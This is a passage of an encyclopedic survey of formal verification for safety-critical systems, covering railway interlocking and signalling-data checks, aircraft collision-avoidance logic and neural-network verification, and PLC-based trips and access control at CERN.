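Researchers began applying automatic checkers to interlockings in the 1990s. A later study of two well-known checkers showed that they could handle only small networks, because larger ones had too many states. Checking large stations became feasible because researchers used the fact that most rules concern only a small part of the track, and toolmakers adopted k-induction with SAT solvers.

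Alstom, Siemens, RATP and the French national railway SNCF now routinely check interlockings this way. The Swedish company Prover Technology lists Network Rail in Britain, New York City Transit and the Stockholm metro among the users of its checker. RATP first ran a Prover tool alongside conventional testing on metro line 3bis in 2009, then used it in production on four other lines.

The British tool SafeCap uses proof by induction to check railway interlockings. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that SafeCap had checked 26 real interlockings in two years. Each interlocking has a general program, which is the same everywhere, and a site-specific part that engineers write for one station or junction, which is the part SafeCap checks. A typical site-specific part can change the state in about 10,000 ways, and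 SafeCap tests each change against about 50 invariants. One invariant is that points may receive a command to move only if no train is on them. This takes about 500,000 small proofs, whereas checking the potentially reachable states one by one would involve around 2²⁰⁰⁰ of them.

The largest of three recent projects needed about 6.2 million proofs and took 265 seconds on a 16-core computer. Manual checks for the same kinds of error take weeks. SafeCap's findings fell into four groups:

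- errors that engineers had to correct;
- weak spots, where a dangerous combination could not occur at present but a change elsewhere in the program might make it possible;
- deliberate exceptions, such as letting one train couple to another;
- false alarms, where the tool failed to prove something true.

The tool fails on fewer than one in 10,000 provable statements, which still allows up to about 50 false alarms among 500,000.

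SafeCap checks established signalling principles, such as keeping a stretch of track clear beyond each red signal. It does not prove that trains never collide. Iliasov and colleagues consider a strict proof of that almost hopeless, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals, and some movements depend on human care. SafeCap's proofs apply only if workers installed the equipment as the plans show. For example, if the plans show two sets of points always moving together but the wiring lets them move separately, the proof does not apply to the real junction.

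At the time, SafeCap only supplemented manual checks and tests, since replacing them would have required a safety case for the tool itself. In *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (2025), Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues write that formal proof is only part of checking a site's configuration, which is itself only part of checking a signalling system. They propose naming each set of checked properties so that engineers neither overlook a requirement nor check it twice.

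### The European standards

European standards grade safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, and interlockings belong to SIL 4. Levels 3 and 4 together cover limits from one dangerous failure in ten million hours (about 1,100 years) to one in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). No test campaign could run long enough to demonstrate the stricter limit, which is one reason for using proofs.

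EN 50128, the standard for railway signalling software since 2001, highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and 4. A supplier that does not use them has to justify its alternative. Bonvoisin points out in *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (2017) that the standard still permits processes based entirely on testing. Only two suppliers used the B method in the early 2000s, and European competition rules prevented RATP from requiring B alone. RATP's tenders therefore required B or another method that the bidder could show had equivalent power of proof.

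EN 50716, published in 2023, replaces EN 50128 and also covers software on trains. It extends the strong recommendation of formal methods to all four safety integrity levels but does not make proof compulsory.

### Configuration data

Railway suppliers reuse the same software on many lines and adapt it with data about track layouts, speed limits and routes. A proof of the software does not show whether this data is right.

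The train whose radio failed in December 2019 blocked the track for another high-speed train, from Paris to Rennes. The signallers sent the second train around it on the neighbouring track. The second train crossed the connecting points at 165 km/h, although their geometry allowed only 100 km/h. The driver had stayed within the displayed limit, which ETCS showed as 170 km/h. Nobody was hurt, and the error came to light because the driver mentioned the rough ride to a manager the next day.

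BEA-TT, the French accident investigator, traced the overspeed of a TGV at La Milesse to one wrong value in the signalling data (*Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse*, 2021). The first check missed the error, and later checks relied on its result. The standards require a separate validation of that speed limit, but nobody carried it out, and the independent assessor did not notice the omission. Engineers had already corrected similar errors without looking for more. The on-board halt condition worked correctly throughout, but it compared the train's speed with the wrong value. BEA-TT recommended formal methods for checking data files.

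Correct data can also fail to arrive. In October 2017 the signalling on a Welsh line stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the British rail accident investigator RAIB, describes how a train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Checking the data files before the line opens cannot prevent this kind of failure. The train needs a rule for missing data, such as assuming the lowest limit.

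RATP used to write a new checking program for each line. It now uses a general tool that reads rules written in B's mathematical notation, so it can check a new requirement by adding a rule instead of writing a program. Siemens built a similar tool and first tried it on data with three deliberate errors. The tool found all three, plus a real error that manual reviewers had missed.

Metro lines have used such tools for years, but main lines have only recently begun using them for ETCS. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) collected 147 rules from the ETCS specifications. One requires at least 5 m between neighbouring balises, the transponders between the rails that tell a train where it is. Only 43 of the rules can be checked from a model of the track, and the team had written 22 of these. The other 104 concern matters such as the on-board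 computer's behaviour, operating procedures and the exact encoding of messages.

The team also wrote 60 rules and tried a first batch of 42 rules on a test station with planted errors. The tool found violations for seven rules, all of them planted, and none for 28. The remaining seven rules had nothing to check because the station lacked the equipment they concern. The tool reports this result separately, since a rule with nothing to check does not show that anything is safe.

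One of the seven rules that caught an error requires speed limits to be positive, so it would have accepted the 170 km/h limit at La Milesse. A rule could catch that mistake only by comparing each limit with the geometry of the points, and only if the geometry data were correct.

Anthropic's language model Claude drafted the rules and much of the surrounding software. A solver applies the rules to the data, and engineers review every draft. In one case, Claude wrote a test scenario in the correct format but with invalid data, and the railway simulator did not load it. The solver cannot detect when a rule misstates the specification, and the team has not yet published how many drafts its reviewers rejected.

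### Cameras on driverless trains

Driverless metros have run since the 1970s without having to recognise obstacles. Fences and platform doors keep people off the track, so the control system can treat a section without a train as empty. Ordinary railways have level crossings and open platforms. An interlocking cannot detect a car stuck on the rails or a fallen tree, so on most lines the driver has to watch for them.

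Machine learning is the main candidate for this task. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) presents a public test for such systems. Software must find tracks and seven kinds of object, including people, road vehicles and signals, in one set of 2,500 images. Another 740 images test whether it can find plants growing on or near the track. Car makers have had comparable tests for years, but earlier railway datasets were small or covered only a few situations.

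The usual way to contain the risk is to let the learned system watch the line in place of the driver and leave the interlocking and the braking curve unchanged. If the camera software can only request braking, a false alarm causes an unnecessary stop, and no error in the software can set a conflicting route or extend a movement authority. Lecomte and Germain mention work along these lines at CLEARSY, in which a formally verified safety controller constrains machine-learning perception. Ter Beek and colleagues do not expect language models to be used in safety-critical railway components, because their behaviour is too hard to predict.

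The separation is weaker if the camera also has to read trackside signals. If the software mistakes a red signal for green, the error works like a false authority, unless a train protection system receives the correct information through another channel.

A camera that can only request braking is still critical to safety on an open line, because it may be the only part of the system that notices a person on the track. European rules allow a simpler approval process if a vision system has similar functions and interfaces to the driver it replaces. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) explain that this comparison is difficult because researchers have published few measurements of how well drivers detect obstacles. They describe the available data on drivers' reaction times and distance from the obstacle for different speeds,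 obstacle sizes and colour contrasts. The train in the braking table needs 1,600 m to stop from 144 km/h, so at that speed a camera can prevent a collision only if it recognises the obstacle from at least that distance.

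## Use in aviation

An aircraft cannot stop in the air and stay safe indefinitely. Even a hovering helicopter eventually runs out of fuel. If a halt condition becomes true during flight, the aircraft needs a fallback, which is a further phase of flight that leads somewhere safer. The usual fallbacks depend on different systems still working.

| Fallback | What must still work | What can defeat it |
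|---|---|---|
| Hand control back to the pilot | Controls, instruments and an alert pilot | Too little time to understand the situation |
| Fly a recovery manoeuvre | Controls, sensors and enough room | A trigger that comes too late |
| Land automatically | Controls, navigation and fuel for many minutes | No suitable runway within range |
| Force the aircraft down | A cut-off separate from the autopilot | People on the ground below |

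Handing back control needs the least equipment, but it depends on the pilot. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The aeroplane was still flyable, but the crew stalled it, and it hit the sea about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Specifying "pilot in control" as a safe state relies on the pilot understanding what is happening.

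Garmin's Autoland can land a small aircraft without a pilot's help. It first handled a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically, chose an airport near Denver, announced its plan by radio and landed. It also reported by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, but according to the operator both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and they chose to leave the system on. Autoland cannot measure consciousness, so it relies on signs such as low cabin pressure. Over an ocean, a small aircraft may have no runway within range for hours, so Autoland may have nowhere to land even when all of its parts work.

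Drones, unlike passenger aircraft, can be forced to the ground as a fallback. European rules for C5 and C6 drones require a way for the remote pilot to end the flight. It must work independently of the automatic flight control, force the drone down and prevent powered horizontal movement. The operator keeps the ground below clear of uninvolved people, and the size of that area depends on how far the drone can travel as it falls. A drone flying at 15 m/s that loses power at a height of 100 m falls for 4.5 seconds and travels up to 68 m horizontally, ignoring air resistance. A parachute that lowers it at 5 m/s softens the impact, but a 10 m/s wind would carry the drone 200 m.

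### TCAS II as a state machine

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, which tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. By 1990 its standard had gone through six extensive revisions but still described a design, partly in about 300 pages of pseudocode, rather than what the system had to do. A committee from industry and government began to write requirements in English. Meanwhile, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992), in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems*, wrote them as a state machine, initially as a research experiment. The committee adopted the state machine as the official requirements and abandoned its own text.

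The notation, the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML), puts states inside states, as statecharts do, and gives the guard of each transition as a table. Each row is a condition, and each column is one combination of conditions that permits the transition. Pilots, airline staff and other reviewers who knew little about software could read these tables and found errors in them.

Leveson and colleagues also separate goals from requirements. The goal of TCAS II is to eliminate near misses, but this cannot be a requirement because no system can achieve it. The pilot carries out the manoeuvre and may respond late or not at all, and the system has to infer other aircraft's positions from imperfect measurements.

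Chan, Anderson and colleagues translated about 30% of a preliminary version of these requirements for a symbolic model checker (*Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, 1998). The model had about 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ states, of which at least 9.6 × 10⁵⁶ were reachable. Each check took less than seven minutes on a 1990s workstation.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Conflicting transitions are never possible at once | False in an early draft, true in a later one |
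| No advice to descend below 1,000 ft above the ground | True |
| No advice to descend faster below 1,450 ft | False, because of a ">" where "≤" belonged |
| Advice to climb comes with a target of at least 1,500 ft/min upwards | False |

In the last failure, the system advises a descent, then a faster descent, and then reverses to a climb because the other aircraft has moved. The cockpit then shows the word for a climb together with a target of at least 1,500 ft/min downwards. Chan and colleagues knew of nobody who had noticed this contradiction before. They had no access to later versions, so the contradiction may never have reached an aircraft.

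The researchers made the model small enough to check by letting the rest of the specification, including most of the logic that tracks other aircraft, behave almost arbitrarily. This caused some false alarms in the check. In one, the advice jumped from a faster climb to a faster descent in a single step, which the full specification forbids. They ruled out such jumps and ran the check again.

The model left out the motion of the aircraft and the behaviour of the pilots, so it could not show that two aircraft will avoid each other if their pilots follow the advice. It also left out air traffic control, whose instructions conflicted with those of TCAS before a collision above Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, while a controller told the first crew to descend. The first crew obeyed the controller, the other crew obeyed TCAS, and the collision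 killed 71 people. The rules at the time did not state clearly enough which instruction took priority, but pilots must now follow TCAS.

### Flight modes and cockpit displays

A flight guidance system calculates the pitch and roll commands that keep an aircraft on its intended path. Its mode logic determines which task is active, such as holding a heading or approaching a runway. The variables in this logic are mostly yes-or-no values and short lists, which suits a model checker.

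In *Bridging the Gap Between Model-Based Development and Model Checking*, Miller (2009) describes an early specification of this logic for the FCS 5000, which the avionics maker Rockwell Collins developed for business and regional jets. The specification had five state diagrams with 36 modes, 172 events and 488 transitions. Each diagram was easy to follow, but a change in one affected at least one of the others. One requirement was that the vertical mode could be "approach" only if the lateral mode was already "approach". The model checker found 17 errors, and engineers found another nine while translating the requirements and preparing the properties to check. The company judged that testing and inspection might have missed 13 of the 17 and would probably have missed one more.

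Simultaneous events caused a class of errors in a similar system that was not fielded. In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues checked 281 requirements against 16 connected state machines in under an hour. One requirement was that pressing the heading switch selects heading mode. The check showed that a simultaneous event could override the switch, and that the switch did nothing on the standby side of the system. Some combinations of simultaneous inputs led to unsafe states, such as two active modes where only one was allowed. The team gave the events priorities so that conflicting events could no longer take effect in the same step.

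Researchers also used a theorem prover to look for switches that the system ignores. If the aircraft is flying too fast and the guidance cues are already on the display, the switch that normally turns them off has no effect. The rule may be sensible, but a pilot who doesn't know it may misjudge which mode the aircraft is in, an error called mode confusion. Even if every state of the machine is safe in itself, the pilot can still act as if the machine were in a different state.

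Rockwell Collins also applied the same tools to the software that controls which information appears on which cockpit screen, and to the logic that handles failed components on a drone (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010, *Software Model Checking Takes Off*).

| System | Reachable states, by component | Properties checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display manager | 9.8 × 10⁹ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ | 563 | 98 |
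| Drone failure logic | 2.1 × 10⁴ to 6.0 × 10¹³ | 62 | 12 |

By the end of the display project, its developers were running the checks themselves after each design change.

Two teams checked the drone's software against the same requirements, one with model checking and the other with tests. Model checking found 12 errors, none rated severe enough to affect flight safety, and the tests found none. This is weaker evidence against testing than it looks, because the published accounts disagree about how much effort went into the tests. Miller reports that the testers spent almost 50% more time than the model-checking team, while the 2010 article reports that they spent almost half as much time and that the tests were not comprehensive.

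On another, similar drone, the software that commands the six control surfaces calculates with floating-point numbers, which the checker could not handle. The engineers converted them to whole numbers and lost some precision. They could confirm an error found this way in the original software, but finding no errors did not prove that the original had none.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X as the successor to TCAS. It replaces much of the hand-written logic with a large table of scores, computed in advance from a model of how encounters develop. The scores include a large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically, and a small penalty for an alert. ACAS X mostly gives the advice with the best score. Because the table weighs collisions against nuisance alerts and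 does not strictly forbid anything, defining which advice is safe requires a separate specification.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) works out, for each kind of advice, the positions from which following it prevents a near collision, and then compares the table of collision-avoidance advice with those positions. Proving something about the table directly was impractical because it divides the possible encounters into 29 million regions.

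For the advice "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", let r be the distance to an intruder in level flight, v the closing speed and h the intruder's height relative to the aircraft at the start. Let H(t) be the least height that the aircraft can have gained by time t if the pilot follows the advice. The intruder's position is safe if, at every future time t,

|r − vt| > 500 ft or h < H(t) − 100 ft.

The intruder is then always either far enough away horizontally or far enough below. A pilot who climbs harder than necessary increases the vertical gap, so one calculation covers every way of following the advice.

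The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more. At that minimum, an aircraft in level flight takes 3.1 seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 ft/min and 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft. If an intruder approaches head-on at the same height, closing at 800 ft/s, the system must advise the pilot when it is at least 4,900 ft away. The trigger must also allow for delay, as with the cart's brakes. If the pilot stays level for five seconds before reacting, the distance rises to 8,900 ft.

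Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the safe regions correct, then compared them with the 648 billion situations for which the table stores scores. The comparison took about eight days on a computer cluster. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advice did not meet the proven condition but some other advice did.

| Question | Counterexamples |
|---|---|
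| Is the advice safe if nothing follows it? | About 15 billion |
| Could later advice still correct it in time? | 32 to 899 million |

The range in the second row comes from different assumptions about the pilot's reaction time and acceleration. Many of the 15 billion were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. The second group is more serious, although it makes up at most 0.14% of the table's entries. That percentage does not measure risk in flight, because some entries describe situations that aircraft rarely meet. The proven conditions are also slightly too strict, so some counterexamples are false alarms.

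In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft/min. An intruder 4,000 ft away and 600 ft higher is descending at 1,500 ft/min, and the two are closing at 200 ft/s. If neither pilot acts, the climbing aircraft passes about 560 ft above the intruder 20 seconds later. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once passes only about 30 ft below the intruder, unless ACAS X changes its advice in time. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and set out to correct it in a later version.

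The comparison covers only the stored situations. In flight, ACAS X estimates scores for situations between the stored ones, and its sensors are imperfect, so neither the table nor the finished system has a proof of safety. The 2016 proof also assumes that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, let the intruder manoeuvre and treat the encounter as a game in which the pilot needs a response to whatever the intruder does. They must limit how hard the intruder can turn or climb, because no aircraft can be sure of escaping a more agile one.

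According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort. The paper presents a method that derives the boundary of a safe region automatically. Much of the original effort went into two descriptions of each region, one convenient for proofs and the other for checking the ACAS X table. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses ACAS X to show how a safety proof for the first description can carry over to the second.

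### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, advises turns to the left or right. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the table. Together the networks needed only a few megabytes, but people could no longer look up a stored answer for each situation.

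In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, an algorithm that can prove statements about such networks. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If each unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the network is a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve easily. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex leaves most units open and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

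Genin, Papusha and colleagues note in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that Reluplex and its successor verified about 50 safety-related properties of these networks. One is that a network gives no alert when the intruder is distant and much slower. Each property concerns a single decision, so a network can satisfy all of them and still steer a drone into another aircraft through a series of turns that each seemed reasonable.

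To rule that out, the analysis has to include the feedback loop in which the network's advice changes the drone's course and the new position becomes the network's next input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) does this by rounding the network's inputs to a fixed grid, so that the network behaves like a large table again. It then searches backwards from collisions to see whether any valid starting position leads to one. The search found many near mid-air collisions, even with perfect sensors and manoeuvres. The original network, without the rounding, produced them too. The paper proved safety only for the rounded version in a limited set of scenarios.

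The main competition for verifying neural networks still concentrates on checking networks alone, which is easier than checking the closed loop of controller and aircraft. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. The ACAS Xu networks have become one of the standard tests. The 2026 contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, again compared the tools' speed and the size of network they can handle. In a typical problem, a tool must determine whether any input in a given range can make the outputs break a rule, so it can do well without modelling an aircraft. Another annual contest, ARCH-COMP, includes closed loops with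 neural networks, but most of its systems have a dozen variables or fewer. A controller that steers by camera has thousands of inputs, and a model of its closed loop must also describe the camera image from every position.

### Run-time assurance in flight

Aircraft engineers can avoid much of this analysis by checking the aircraft's path instead of its controller, as in the Simplex architecture. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in 2014. In this system, the untrusted controller is usually a human pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious.

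The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a digital map of the ground. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot.

The height needed for recovery can be estimated like a braking distance. A pull-up at 5 g leaves at least 4 g, or 39 m/s², to bend the path upwards. At 250 m/s, the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of at most 1,600 m. In a 30° dive, it loses about 210 m in the pull-up, plus 125 m if it first takes a second to roll, for a total of about 340 m. In a 60° dive, the same manoeuvre loses about 1,010 m. A fixed minimum height would therefore trigger recovery too late in a steep dive and interrupt harmless low flying.

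The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. It therefore waits until almost the last moment, when an attentive pilot would already have pulled up. The designers accepted some crashes that an earlier trigger might prevent, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering. In 2016 the system recovered an F-16 in Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, but it cannot avoid a mast that is missing from its map.

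ASTM International generalised this design in its standard F3269, first published in 2017 for drones and extended to other aircraft in 2021. The standard has the same parts as Simplex, but allows more than one backup and covers the component that supplies trustworthy sensor data to the monitor. The strict development rules apply to the parts around the untrusted controller, so the controller itself can be a neural network.

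Learned controllers have flown a full-sized jet under a similar arrangement. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test other control systems. Programs trained by reinforcement learning flew it for more than 17 hours in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The aircraft disconnects the experimental software when it exceeds set limits, and safety pilots on board can also switch it off. The US defence research agency DARPA reported that the pilots never had to switch it off during the dogfights.

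Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the campaign's 21 flights. Even if a single unchanged version had flown all 21 without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The case for safety rested on the limits and the pilots, and an aircraft without a crew has no pilots aboard to fall back on.

### What regulators accept

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) normally expect airborne software to follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard. It applies up to 71 objectives, depending on how much harm a failure could do. Most call for evidence that the requirements are sound, that the code meets them, and that tests have covered both.

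DO-333, a supplement to the avionics software standard DO-178C, lets a developer meet many of the standard's objectives with formal proof instead of reviews and some tests. The notation must have an exact meaning, and the developer must justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The check of the second drone's control-surface software used rounded numbers, so it would fail this condition. Some tests on the actual computer are still required, because a proof about a program does not cover the hardware it runs on. Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380 before DO-333 existed.

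Neural networks fit poorly with DO-178C, which calls for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. No single weight in a network implements a requirement such as "do not turn towards the intruder", so regulators have started to write separate guidance.

| Body | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Proposed guidance of November 2025, open for comment until February 2026 | AI that assists people or shares tasks with them |
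| FAA | Roadmap of 2024 | Principles for assuring the safety of AI, without a procedure for approval |
| SAE International and EUROCAE | Joint draft standard, ARP6983 / ED-324 | A development process for aircraft products that contain machine learning |

EASA's proposal would also apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. It leaves out systems that act with little or no human oversight, which most need their own fallback. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use. The joint draft covers only the first kind, so it excludes a controller that changes itself in flight.

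## Use in industrial plants, locks and bridges

A chemical plant, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually reach a safe state by shutting down. Most processes die down once the feed valves close and the heating goes off. Plant engineers build a separate system whose only task is to stop the plant, with its own sensors, valves and a computer independent of the one that runs the process.

### One system optimises, another trips

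Suppose gas reacts under pressure in a closed vessel. The *basic process control system* keeps adjusting the feed and temperature to make as much product as possible. The *safety instrumented system* acts only when the pressure reaches a fixed limit, called the trip point, which is its halt condition. It then closes the feed valves, whatever the other system is doing. Engineers call this a trip.

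*Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, distinguishes interlocks from trips. An interlock blocks an action that could start a hazard, such as opening a vessel under pressure, and releases automatically once the danger has passed. It acts as a guard on a transition between states. A trip acts after the process has left its safe limits, and it should latch until someone resets it, unless the plant's owner can justify an automatic reset.

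The process industry's standard is IEC 61511. Its first edition (IEC 2003) requires enough separation that the basic control system cannot compromise the safety system. After a trip, the process must normally stay in the safe state until someone starts a reset. The standard also normally requires a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the safety system's computer. A 2016 edition replaced the first but kept the separation requirement.

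The standard also requires the written specification to give the safe state, trip point, response time, reset rules and highest acceptable rate of false trips for each trip. The designer must also look for states that are safe one at a time but dangerous together. For example, a vessel can safely release its gas to a flare, which burns it, but the flare may be overloaded if every vessel on the site does so at once.

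### Safety integrity levels

A plant may run for years before a trip has to act, and a fault in the trip can stay hidden all that time. For trips that act at most about once a year, the general standard IEC 61508 therefore defines safety integrity levels (SILs) by the average probability that the trip fails when it is needed. The hourly failure limits used for railway interlockings apply to functions that operate continuously or often.

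| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

According to HSE, a person responding to an alarm typically fails one time in ten. Designers may not claim a risk reduction factor of ten or more for a basic control system that does not meet the safety standards. Under IEC 61511, they should avoid relying on SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, where they reasonably can, by making the process safer or adding other layers of protection.

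The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a trip that protects a plant against high pressure. It has three pressure sensors, of which two must agree, a duplicated computer, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. A valve develops a dangerous hidden fault 2.1 times per million hours, and staff test it once a year. On average a fault goes unnoticed for half a year, so at a random moment a single valve is out of order with probability

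2.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0092.

If two such valves failed independently, the probability that both were out of order would be about 0.0001. But the Association assumes that 10% of the faults disable both valves at once, for example because of dirt in the pipe or a repeated maintenance error. These shared faults contribute 0.0009 to the probability, so they account for most of the risk.

| Part of the trip | Probability of failure when needed | Share of the total |
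|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 0.000236 | 18% |
| Computer | 0.000002 | 0.1% |
| Valves | 0.00105 | 81% |
| Whole trip | 0.00129 | 100% |

The trip fails about once in 777 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. If the pressure reaches the trip point once every ten years, the trip would fail on average once in about 7,770 years.

That figure assumes the yearly test finds every fault. In the Association's example, the test checks that the valve closes in time but not that the closed valve holds back the gas, and internal leaks make up 15% of valve faults. With imperfect tests and a larger allowance for shared faults among the sensors, the figure drops from 777 to 295. The trip is still SIL 2, but a plant that needs its risk cut by a factor of 500 could no longer rely on it.

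The computer's tiny share is also misleading, because the calculation covers only random hardware faults. If an engineer enters the wrong trip point, the trip will fail every time, even if all the valves work perfectly.

### Programmable logic controllers

The computer in such a system is usually a *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a rugged industrial machine that repeats one short program continuously. In each round, or *scan*, it copies all its inputs into memory, runs the program on the copy, and sends the results to its outputs. The copy does not change while the program runs, so a model can represent each scan as a single transition.

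The scan also limits how quickly the PLC can react. If a signal changes just after the PLC has read its inputs, the PLC does not read the change until the next scan, almost a full scan later, and it updates the output by the end of that scan. It therefore reacts within two scans. If it starts a scan every 0.3 seconds, this takes at most 0.6 seconds, in which the warehouse cart would travel up to 1.2 m before receiving the command to brake.

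The program must finish within its scan, so each PLC contains a watchdog that stops the PLC if it doesn't. A sensor must hold its signal for longer than a scan, because a signal that comes and goes between two readings has no effect. When a stop signal passes through several PLCs, their delays add up. With three in a row, the bound is 1.8 seconds, plus the network delay and the time the valve or brake takes to move.

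### Standard machine states

Packaging companies buy machines from many manufacturers and want all the machines to stop and restart the same way. PackML, an industry standard, therefore gives every machine the same 17 states, four of which concern stopping, and the same commands for moving between them.

| State | What the machine is doing | How it leaves the state |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Coming to a controlled stop | To "stopped", when it has finished |
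| Stopped | Standing still | On a reset command, towards "idle" |
| Aborting | Stopping fast after a serious fault | To "aborted", when it has finished |
| Aborted | Standing still, with the fault on record | On a clear command, towards "stopped" |

An abort overrides an ordinary stop. An aborted machine needs three separate commands (clear, reset and start) before it can produce anything again, so no single mistaken command can restart it.

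PackML's state names don't guarantee that a machine will stop in time. A machine leaves the "stopping" state when its own program signals that it has finished, and a broken sensor may prevent that signal. The manufacturer has to add a time limit, after which the machine aborts. PackML also usually runs in the ordinary controller, so the emergency stop still needs its own circuit.

### Checking PLC programs at CERN

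CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has more than 1,000 programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and develops PLCverif, a free tool that translates PLC programs into models and passes them to a model checker. CERN uses it, for example, to check the system that keeps people away from the beam of the Super Proton Synchrotron, a 7 km ring. The ring has 16 access zones with doors, emergency handles and keys. Every zone runs the same program but with different settings, so testing one zone gives little evidence about the others.

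Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, checked parts of this program for every possible setting.

| What the function decides | Combinations of inputs and settings | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a group of doors is safe | 5.0 × 10⁵⁵⁵ | 41 s for 16 checks | No violation |
| Whether the beam may be switched on | 6.5 × 10⁹¹ | 93 s | The specification lacked a variable |
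| Whether to release an access key | 6.5 × 10⁹¹ | 147 s | The program lacked variables |

The engineers corrected the program before the system went into service. The largest number of combinations caused the least trouble, because the difficulty depends more on the structure of the formula than on how many combinations there are. Other functions in the same system were too complex for the tool.

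The size of program a checker can handle often depends on what the model leaves out. In a presentation by CERN (2014), the full model of a 600-line program controlling an on-off device had about 10²¹⁸ potential states. General simplifications cut this to 10³⁶, and a check took 161 seconds. When the tool also dropped everything irrelevant to one requirement, 10¹⁰ states remained and the check took half a second.

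*Formal verification of industrial control systems* (Darvas, 2016) describes checks on the safety program of a plant where CERN tests superconducting magnets. The checks found 14 problems before the program went into use. Four were misunderstood requirements, and six were problems that the team's tests could not have found. Some of the 14 would have prevented a harmless magnet test, and others would have let a dangerous one begin.

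*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how CERN also checked a complete access program for GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. The program used ready-made Siemens functions whose code the manufacturer keeps secret, which is a common obstacle in industry. For each function, the team wrote a substitute from the manual and from simulations, then proved that it behaved like the original in every simulated case. One substitute took about 100 lines of code. The proof of the whole program therefore assumes that the originals also behave like their substitutes in cases that were not simulated.

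Timers are also difficult to check. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a competing tool, criticises PLCverif because its main checker covers only a limited number of scans, and the alternative runs into state explosion when a program contains timers or counters. Bounded checking does have this limit. A one-hour timer in a PLC with a 0.3-second scan runs for 12,000 scans, so a check of the first 100 covers only 30 seconds.

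### Computed supervisors for Dutch locks and bridges

Rijkswaterstaat, which runs the main roads and waterways of the Netherlands, has supported the most extensive practical work on supervisor synthesis. Its locks suit the method because they have many simple parts and a few strict rules. A ship enters a chamber between two sets of gates, and the water rises or falls to the level on the other side. If both sets of gates open at once, water rushes through the chamber.

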